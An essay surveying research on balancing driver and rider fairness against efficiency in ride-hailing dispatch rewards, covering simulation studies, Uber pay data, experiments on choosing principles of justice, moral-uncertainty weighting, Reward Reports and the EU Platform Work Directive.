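In *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling*, Raman, Shah and Dickerson (2021) found that the best objective could depend on fleet size. They simulated shared rides using New York taxi data from 2016, training dispatchers on several days and testing them on 4 April. One dispatcher maximised the number of requests served and another maximised drivers' total income. Two more maximised total income minus a penalty, one for differences in service between ten neighbourhoods and the other for differences in pay between drivers.

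With 50 drivers, the dispatcher that penalised unequal pay served the largest share of requests, both overall and in the worst-served neighbourhood. With 200 drivers, the dispatcher trained to serve requests did best on both measures. Raman and colleagues think equalising pay favours short, cheap trips, so drivers have time to serve more requests, but a larger fleet runs out of short trips.

That may be right, but no dispatcher could serve more requests than one that really maximised the number served. With 50 drivers, another dispatcher served more than the one trained for that objective, which must therefore have fallen short of the Pareto front. With 200 drivers, the dispatcher trained to maximise total income earned less than the one trained to serve requests, so it fell short too. The comparison also favoured the pay-equality objective, because Raman and colleagues tried seven weights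 for it, while the request objective had no weight to vary. The best of seven attempts can beat a single attempt partly by luck, especially on one day of test data.

With 200 drivers, penalising unequal pay brought drivers' incomes closer together by lowering all of them. No objective raised the lowest earners' pay above what they received when the dispatcher aimed only to serve as many requests as possible.

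The penalty makes this possible because it uses the variance of pay, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one policy pays two drivers $100 and $140, and another pays them $80 and $90. The variances are 400 and 25. With a weight of ⅔ on variance, the scores are

first policy: 240 − ⅔ × 400 = −26.7

second policy: 170 − ⅔ × 25 = 153.3

The dispatcher chooses the second policy, although it leaves both drivers worse off. The first policy is better by both maximin and total benefit. An operator who wants to help poorly paid drivers should therefore be wary of a formula that rewards equality regardless of who gains.

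Raman and colleagues also tried redistributing drivers' income afterwards, without changing the matching. They estimated each driver's contribution with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It averages how much a driver adds to total income over every order in which the drivers could join. Suppose two riders will pay $10 and $5. Ana can serve only the first, Cara can serve only the second, and Ben can serve either. If Ana and Cara take the trips, Ben earns nothing, but his Shapley value is $5.83 because he could have replaced either of them. Ana's is also $5.83, and Cara's is $3.33.

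Each driver then keeps a fixed share of her earnings and pays the rest into a pool. The pool goes to drivers whose remaining pay is below their Shapley value, in proportion to the shortfall. If drivers keep 80%, Ana has $8 left, Ben has nothing and Cara has $4. Only Ben is below his Shapley value, so he receives the full $3 in the pool, and the drivers' total pay is still $15.

In the simulation, when drivers kept 90% of their earnings, doubling a driver's contribution still raised her pay by about 80% on average, so she had a good reason to keep working. Pooling the rest seems a better way to help low earners than sending cars on less useful trips. It still involves a conflict, since Ana loses $2 and might leave for a platform with no pool, a possibility the simulation didn't test.

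### Better methods and smaller losses

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, criticise Raman and colleagues' dispatchers for giving up a great deal of efficiency and for needing complete retraining whenever an operator changes the weight on fairness. Their alternative keeps an existing dispatcher and adjusts the score of each possible match:

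new score = old score + δ × (average income − driver's income) × value of the trip

Incomes are scaled so that the highest earner has 1, and δ sets the strength of the adjustment. With δ = 1 and an average income of 0.5, a trip worth 10 points gains 2 if it goes to a driver at 0.3 and loses 2 if it goes to one at 0.7. A milder version gives the bonus without the penalty. The operator can change δ while the system is running. A similar rule for passengers favours requests from areas where the service has turned away more people.

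In Kumar and colleagues' simulations, the best version was considerably fairer than Raman and colleagues' method and served almost as many requests as a leading dispatcher that ignored fairness. If this holds up elsewhere, much of the earlier conflict between fairness and service came from how the systems were trained and could be avoided. Kumar and colleagues still report small losses in service, as we would expect near the Pareto front.

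In simulations with data from Shenzhen and New York, HCRide, the system that rewards similar waiting times across a city, raised efficiency by about 2%, passenger fairness by about 5% and the match with drivers' preferences by about 10% compared with earlier methods. As with Lyft, this shows that the earlier methods left room for improvement. To find out how much fairness reduces the other two measures within HCRide, a company would have to vary the weight on fairness and compare the results.

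### A penalty that grows during the week

A fairness weight that works over an hour may be far too strong over a week. *Long-term Fairness in Ride-Hailing Platform* (Kang, Chan and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a dispatcher maximises total earnings minus a multiple of their variance, the variance grows over time and the fairness term comes to dominate the objective.

Suppose one driver earns $20 an hour and another earns $30. After t hours, their total is 50t and the variance is 25t². With a weight of 0.1 on the variance, the score is

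50t − 2.5t²

The score is 47.5 after one hour, 250 after ten and 247.5 after eleven. The eleventh hour lowers the score even though both drivers earn money during it. The weight has stayed the same, but a dispatcher that maximizes the score would have both drivers stop after ten hours.

Kang and colleagues designed their own formula for combining earnings and fairness so that the balance would hold over a longer period. A simple correction for the example is to replace the variance with its square root, the standard deviation. This grows as 5t, in proportion to the total, so the balance stays the same however long the drivers work.

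As in any weighted sum, the weight also depends on the units. Raman and colleagues used weights from 0 to 1 for differences in pay, but from 100 million to 10 billion for differences in the share of requests served in each neighbourhood, because those shares are fractions and their variance is tiny.

Kang and colleagues also added forecasts of demand. If Ana and Ben have each earned $100 by late afternoon and the only remaining job is a $40 trip near Ben, they will finish with unequal pay. A dispatcher that had forecast the trip could have given Ana more work earlier. Because Kang and colleagues believe drivers care more about weekly than daily pay, they simulated a week, treating the first three days as history and testing on the last three. They report better results than earlier methods on a public dataset.

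Better forecasts, like better matching, can reduce the conflict by letting the dispatcher help one driver without sending a car far out of its way. However, the study's measure compares total weekly earnings without adjusting for hours worked. Sühr and colleagues tried hourly earnings because of this problem.

### When riders cancel on some drivers

The conflict is sharpest when riders discriminate. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (Xu and Xu, 2020) considers riders who cancel after seeing a driver's name and photo. A company that wants completed trips will send these riders the drivers they prefer, so the other drivers will get less work.

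Their simulation used New York taxi trips from 4 to 5 pm on 31 January 2013, when drivers were plentiful. The records didn't include race, so they labelled drivers and riders "advantaged" or "disadvantaged" at random in realistic proportions and made up the acceptance rates. Advantaged riders accepted advantaged drivers 80% of the time and disadvantaged drivers 55%.

Suppose 100 advantaged riders each receive one offer. If all the offers go to advantaged drivers, riders complete 80 trips. To give two equally large groups of drivers about the same number of trips, the company would have to send 41 offers to advantaged drivers and 59 to disadvantaged ones. Each group would then complete about 33 trips, for a total of about 65, which is 15 fewer.

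When riders are more prejudiced, giving drivers equal numbers of trips sharply reduces the total. Suppose riders always accept one driver but accept another only 1% of the time. For each driver to expect one trip, the company would have to offer 100 of 101 riders to the second driver and one to the first. It would then expect to complete two trips instead of 101. Xu and Xu use a case like this to prove that no method can guarantee high scores on both profit and fairness in every situation. For example, a method that always achieves at least 40% of the best possible profit can't also guarantee more than 60% of the best possible fairness.

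The simulated results were well above the guarantees. When there were many drivers for each rider, shifting weight towards fairness helped the least-matched drivers a great deal and reduced profit relatively little. When drivers were scarcer, Xu and Xu's method earned more than a simple rule that always offered the most profitable match, even though that rule was meant to maximise profit. This is another case of an inefficient system earning less than it could.

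Xu and Xu measure fairness by how often each type of driver gets a match, so two groups could score the same even if one got all the long, well-paid trips. They also treat riders' prejudice as fixed. A company might weaken it by hiding photos until the car arrives or charging for suspicious cancellations, which would move the front. However, hiding photos could make it harder for riders to check that they are getting into the right car.

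### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

In these simulations, the company never changes its share of the fare. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied real pay records from 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom. It compared the periods before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay for each trip. Afterwards, drivers earned less and Uber kept a larger share. Pay also became less predictable and more unequal between drivers, and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. Uber disputed the figures.

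The drivers in this comparison may not be typical, because they chose to take part and researchers recruited them with the help of trade union organisers. The comparison also lacked a group of similar drivers who kept the old system. If many new drivers joined around the time of the change, for example, waiting times could have risen under either system.

Still, the results are a reason for caution about the Lyft trial, because they suggest that a company's revenue can rise even as its system moves away from the front. A larger share for the company takes money from drivers, whether or not the dispatcher is efficient. Longer waits suggest that the service may also have been using drivers' time less well. Uber has the records to test this, and could publish hourly pay after costs, waiting time and its share of fares for all its drivers, before and after the change.

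## Who should choose the weights

Pay records can show how a company like Uber divides its fares, but someone still has to decide whether the division is fair and what a ride is worth, and at present the company usually does. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed leaving the choice to people who don't know how it will affect them, sharing it among people who know, or dividing the weight between several moral principles. The European Union more modestly requires companies to tell workers something about what they have chosen.

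### Choosing without knowing your own place

Rawls argued that people who didn't know their place in society would agree to put the worst-off first. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups of students, usually five at a time, and they describe the results in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Each group studied and discussed four principles, and had to agree unanimously on one: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum income, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between rich and poor. A random draw then assigned each member an income, and the experimenters paid them real money in proportion to it.

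Of 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland, 63 chose the average with a floor. Ten chose the highest average, seven chose the limit on the gap, and one chose maximin.

The groups' favourite is close to restricted utility, which Rawls thought people couldn't accept in good faith. But these groups were choosing how to divide a few dollars, whereas Rawls was writing about people's prospects over a whole life. The random draw also let them think about their chances, which Rawls ruled out. And a group that has to agree unanimously will probably settle on a compromise if there is one on the list.

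The result is also weak evidence against maximising total benefit, because the groups maximised average income, not average utility. An extra dollar does more good for someone poor, so a utilitarian could also want an income floor.

Later studies give the floor some further support. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) compared the Polish and American sessions and found much the same preference in both countries. A study in the Philippines by de la Cruz-Doña and Martina (2000) also found groups willing to agree on a floor. Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003) asked individuals to judge income distributions instead of asking groups to agree on a principle. A sizeable minority made choices that fitted maximin, so the results seem to depend on the method.

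Frohlich and Oppenheimer also had some groups earn their money by correcting spelling mistakes and then redistribute it under a principle. People who received transfers worked harder when their group had chosen the principle than when the experimenters had imposed it. If that holds for drivers, a company may have a practical reason to consult them, whatever they decide.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice*. In five studies with 2,508 participants, people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. In one version, they played a tree-harvesting game in which some players had much better fields than others. The assistant could help either where it would add most to the group's harvest or the players who were worst off. People who didn't know their own position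 chose to help the worst-off more often than people who did, and their attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain this difference. They also mentioned fairness more often as a reason and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them.

This result and the earlier experiments can easily both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Weidinger and colleagues offered a choice between two principles, without the option of a floor. Someone who would have preferred a floor had to pick one of the extremes, and may well have found maximin less objectionable.

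An operator could run a similar exercise before setting her reward, with a draw to decide who will be a driver, a rider or a shareholder. This should reduce self-interest, but it won't supply knowledge that the participants lack. For example, a group in which nobody has ever waited for a wheelchair-accessible car may undervalue such cars.

### Asking the people affected

People who use a service know more about it than people who don't. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from shops to organisations that need it. Somebody has to decide which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one shortens the volunteer's journey, but a more distant one may serve poorer people or may have received nothing for weeks.

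About two dozen donors, volunteers, employees and representatives of recipient organisations each built a model of how they would choose who receives a donation. Most compared pairs of possible recipients, and an algorithm estimated from their answers how much weight they put on factors such as distance, poverty and time since the last donation. Participants could also write the scoring rules themselves. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. With three options, it gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third.

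Participants said the models represented their views well. Lee and colleagues report that the combined algorithm improved the distribution of food, and that building it exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's staff made decisions. The method suits ride-hailing because nobody has to state a weight directly, but pairwise comparisons can also be unstable, as Baron's shopping questions showed.

However, the participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count. On average, they gave employees 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. People who ate the food had no separate share. Employees see the whole operation, which is a sensible reason to give them the largest share, but these shares are also weights, and someone could dispute each of them.

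Three of the earlier ride-hailing policies, P1 ($20 a ride), P3 ($12.25) and P4 ($30), illustrate the effect. Riders would probably rank them P3, P1, P4. The company and its drivers both earn most under P4 and least under P3, so they would rank them P4, P1, P3. If the three groups have equal votes, P4 gets 4 points, P1 gets 3 and P3 gets 2. If riders have more than half the vote, P3 wins. P1 never wins outright. One vote per person would favour riders heavily because there are far more of them, while one vote per group gives the company and drivers two of the three votes.

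The vote can also leave out the people with the most at stake. Drivers who quit over low pay won't see an invitation sent through the app, and drivers who work 60 hours a week have little time for workshops. Paying people to attend would make it easier for those working long hours to take part.

Participants also need figures to argue from. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool developed with a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado to estimate how much of each fare the platform keeps. The tool collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months, and organisers said it helped them influence a state law on transparency. The platform's share cancels out of the equally weighted reward, so drivers invited to discuss that reward would need their own evidence of the share. Data from only 45 drivers can't show what a typical driver experiences, but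 it gave the union stronger evidence than anecdotes.

### Weighting principles by how likely they are to be right

Voting makes most sense when people disagree with each other. A single operator may also be unsure, thinking that maximin is probably right but that total benefit might be. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that she should treat this like any other uncertainty. She would give each principle a credence, meaning her probability that it is right, and choose the option with the best average score, weighted by those credences. MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord develop the approach in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020).

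If p is her credence in maximin and the rest goes to total benefit, then

score = p × lowest utility + (1 − p) × total utility

This is a weighted sum, and it has the same problem with units. Of the three dispatching changes (O1, O2 and O3), O2 scores 14 higher than O1 on total benefit, while O1 scores 4 higher than O2 on maximin. The operator would therefore choose O2 unless her credence in maximin was above 78%. But a utilitarian could instead use the average utility of the three groups, which ranks the options in the same way. That reduces the gap of 14 to 4.7, and the operator would choose O1 once her credence in maximin passed 54%.

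One reply is to give every principle's scores the same spread, so that no principle gets extra influence just because its numbers are bigger. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) defend this in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*. Their method, variance normalisation, rescales each principle's scores using their average and standard deviation, much as GDPO does with a language model's separate rewards.

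| Option | Lowest utility | Total | Lowest, rescaled | Total, rescaled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 15 | 97 | 1.22 | −0.86 | 0.36 |
| O2 | 11 | 111 | −1.22 | 1.40 | 0.18 |
| O3 | 13 | 99 | 0.00 | −0.54 | −0.54 |

With equal credences, O1 now wins, whether the utilitarian column uses totals or averages. But the spread depends on which options are listed. Suppose somebody proposes a fourth change that would leave the groups with utilities of 1, 39 and 60. Both principles rank it below O2, but it greatly increases the spread of the lowest utilities. The difference of 4 between O1 and O2 therefore counts for less, and O2 wins. The free ride service affected the scores from 0 to 1 in the same way.

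The operator can avoid this by measuring the spread over a broad set of options that she fixes in advance. That seems the best available answer, though she then has to defend her choice of set.

Another reply is to ignore the sizes of the scores and combine only the principles' rankings of the options. MacAskill proposed a Borda count for principles that only rank options. Suppose the operator has a credence of one third in each of maximin, total benefit and equal gains. Suppose also that the operator ranks options under equal gains by the smallest gain, then the next smallest. O3 gets 4 points, O2 gets 3 and O1 gets 2. O3 is an attractive compromise because it ranks first under equal gains and second under the other two principles.

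Adding similar options to the list can change the result of a Borda count. With two slightly worse copies of O2 on the list, O2 gets 9 points and O3 gets 8. A company that wanted O2 could easily arrange this. MacAskill's remedy is to let similar options share their influence, which requires someone to judge how similar they are. A Borda count also ignores how much is at stake, so a principle by which an option is a disaster has no more influence than one by which it is a slight inconvenience.

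In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested two ways for a learning system to combine conflicting moral theories. They used simulated trolley problems, in which the system can save several people by harming one. In the first method, Nash voting, a separate learner for each theory spends a budget of votes on the system's actions, and theories with higher credence get larger budgets. This method had trouble accounting for the stakes and finding compromises. The second method, which rescaled each theory's preferences by their variance, did both better. Spreading credence over several theories could curb extreme behaviour that resulted from training on one theory alone. However, the simulated worlds were tiny, and the researchers wrote each theory's reward by hand, which is the hard part for a ride-hailing company.

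None of this shows where the credences should come from. An operator who reports a 70% credence in the principle that suits her shareholders would be hard to refute. The method is more useful for testing how much the disagreement matters. In the table, O1 beats O2 at any credence in maximin above about 48%. Two people with credences of 60% and 90% can therefore both adopt O1 without resolving their disagreement, provided they accept the rescaling.

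### Keeping a public record

Even if nobody can prove that a set of weights is right, the people who chose it can still explain their choice and say when they will review it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for this purpose. The paper describes reward design as "a political decision" because the choice of what to optimise can reshape the activity around a system and put some people at risk.

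Facebook's decision to promote "meaningful social interactions" increased negative and divisive content. According to a former employee, the system had become so complex that Facebook's data scientists couldn't trace the harm back to the change. Facebook was adjusting hundreds of parameters several times a day, so a description of the system written once at launch wouldn't have helped much.

A Reward Report has six sections, covering who runs the system, what it optimises and why, whom it affects, how engineers built it, how they tested it, and how they will maintain it. The maintenance section includes a log of changes and a list of events that should trigger a review. The report also separates performance metrics, which the operator wants to improve, from oversight metrics, which she watches for trouble. For a dispatcher, rides per hour might be a performance metric and the longest waits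 an oversight metric.

Gilbert and colleagues pay particular attention to changes outside the system's own data, which they call exogenous feedback. Suppose cheap rides draw passengers off the buses and the city then cuts its night routes. The dispatcher would record higher demand, and its reward would rise. People would probably miss the harm unless they had listed bus passengers among those affected.

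The proposal includes three example reports but no evidence that writing one changes what a company does. Gilbert (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, hopes that regulators will use the reports to hold designers liable for harm. This liability might also discourage a company from listing every failure it can foresee. A report should probably state the exchange rates as well as the weights. "All weights equal 1" is accurate for the class reward, but a driver would learn more from "the system gives the same score however we divide your fare".

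### What European law requires

Article 9 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated decision-making systems and "the relative importance of those main parameters". Platforms must also explain how a worker's behaviour affects the decisions. The systems covered include those that assign work and set pay for individual jobs.

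Platforms have to give this information in writing and in plain language by a worker's first day, before any change that affects working conditions, and whenever a worker asks. Self-employed drivers have the right to it too. The maximum fine, as in the EU's data protection law, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The directive doesn't define "relative importance". Decision analysts object that importance weights mean little without the ranges of the quantities being weighted, and the same objection applies to this phrase. Wang and Fielbaum cite a legal analysis according to which the directive calls for disclosure of parameters and logic but not formulas. On that reading, a company could truthfully disclose equal weights without mentioning that they make one ride worth one dollar.

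A company might also argue that the parameters are the facts its dispatcher uses, such as a driver's location and rating, and that the weights in the reward only shaped the dispatcher's training. That reading would defeat much of the purpose, since the weights help determine what the dispatcher does with those facts. Courts will have to settle the question. Whatever they decide, drivers will probably act on what they learn, so a company should check how well its rules work once drivers know them.

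In 2020, before the directive, a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was discriminatory because it lowered the ranking of riders who missed booked shifts, even if they had been ill or on strike. If Deliveroo had disclosed how much a missed shift counted, riders could have objected much sooner.

The directive gives more workers a right to be told about these systems than a right to be consulted on them. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing the systems or changing them substantially, and a platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay the reasonable costs of an expert to advise the representatives. But these consultation rules cover only workers with an employment relationship. This makes another of the directive's rules more important, which presumes that workers are employees when the facts show that the platform directs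 and controls them. The directive gives passengers no right to learn about the weights or comment on them, although the reward also trades off their fares and waiting times.

Consultation may be hard to arrange even for employees. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, report that Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2026 that a delivery area run purely through an app can't have its own works council, the usual body for such consultation. In Ireland, many companies have no worker representatives, and the directive allows such companies to inform their workers directly.

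Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a count by EUobserver reported by the Hungarian news site 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Several others, including Malta, Cyprus, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia, already had laws covering parts of it. As of late November, eight countries, including Germany, hadn't even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026).

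Lithuania's government had been divided over whether a person or an algorithm should set the price of a ride, as Savickas (2026) reported in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?*. Parliament passed the law just in time, on 1 December, by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. According to TV3's *Pavežėjams ir kurjeriams*, one member complained that it still didn't make clear how workers would negotiate prices or who would do the checking in a dispute. Fines for breaking the new rules won't begin until 2028.

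Elsewhere, drivers may have to wait longer. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and judges can fine them, but this often takes years. *Zero for 27* (Thoughts of European, 2026) explains that, in the meantime, a worker can't rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. National courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but a driver in Paris who asks a platform how much her pay counts in its decisions can't yet use Article 9 to demand an answer.
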